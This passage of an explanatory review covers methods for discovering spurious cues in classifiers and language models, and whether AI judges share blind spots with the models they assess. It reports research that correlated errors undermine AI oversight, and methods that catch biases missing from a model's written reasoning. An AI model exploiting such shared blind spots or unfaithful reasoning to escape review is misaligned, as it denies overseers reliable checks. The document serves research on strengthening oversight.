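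Parent and colleagues also used 16 of the extracted descriptions per query to predict which pictures would rank in the top 5 percent. The predictions scored 0.93 on average, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The descriptions therefore capture much of what the model responds to. The score does not measure whether the model should respond to those things, and Parent and colleagues say SPELUNKA does not replace human judgement when the stakes are high.

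Other systems get their descriptions differently. Wu, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *Discover and Cure*, search a prepared list of concepts for those whose influence varies between clusters of the training data. They acknowledge that this fails when the correlation is complete, for example if every cat in the data is on a bed. *UNBOX* (2026) needs only a classifier's output probabilities. It generates pictures that the classifier confidently assigns to a class, and another model describes what the pictures have in common. Retraining with these descriptions gave a worst-group accuracy of 88.6 percent on Waterbirds.

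*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) tests whether a concept influences a model's decisions by comparing rewrites that strengthen the concept with rewrites that weaken it, much as RewardExplainer does. If the model approves only the stronger version in 30 cases and only the weaker version in 10, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The method also checks whether the model's written reasoning cites the concept, so it can find biases that someone who only read the reasoning would miss.

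### Would an AI judge share the cue?

A rewriting test measures the behavior of the model under study, so the result does not depend on another model's judgments, provided that the rewrites change only what they should. But an AI system usually proposes the candidate cues, and it may also decide which of them are undesirable. If that system learned from data similar to that of the model under study, it may miss a spurious cue that the model uses, or classify it as acceptable.

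A stronger judge may be less independent of the model it judges. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. This agreement was substantially higher for more accurate models, and for models with the same developer or architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, even after allowing for their higher accuracy.

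A different kind of judge may not be enough either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialised decision models. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, and the errors of a second decision model, from another company, also correlated with the language models' errors. Some of this agreement may come from inconsistent human ratings or unstated conventions rather than shared training, but the data could not separate these causes.

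If three judges each miss 10 percent of cues and their errors are independent, all three will miss the same cue only 0.1 percent of the time. But if they share a blind spot that covers 8 percent of cues, all three will miss at least 8 percent, and adding a fourth judge with the same blind spot would not lower that minimum.

Giving a judge different information may help more than replacing the judge. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) found that a judge's success depended more on its connection to the task than on which judge was used or how it was tuned. In one example, a judge flagged an answer once it could also see three passages. Similarly, a judge that can see whether a meeting took place has evidence that the assistant's polite confirmation cannot provide. *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026) uses medical reports and patient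 records to explain an image classifier's failures. These sources can reveal a cue that a captioning model would not mention.

### One judgement for many cases

None of this requires a person to inspect every example. A person can decide once that the colour of a photograph is irrelevant to a television's price, and a program can apply that decision to millions of pictures. With recorded variables, too, one judgement about how the labellers worked covers the whole data set.

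An AI judge can make many of these decisions without asking anyone. It can tell that a waterbird on land is still a waterbird, because people have written a great deal about birds. It still relies on human judgement, but people supplied that judgement earlier and for other purposes.

Existing text is less helpful when a cue is ambiguous. Ravuru and Srivastava found that headings helped predict which of two factual answers was preferred. Headings can make an answer easier to use, or only make it look more thorough. Researchers can use a language model to guess which mattered to the people who asked, but its training text contains many answers that people liked for the wrong reason.
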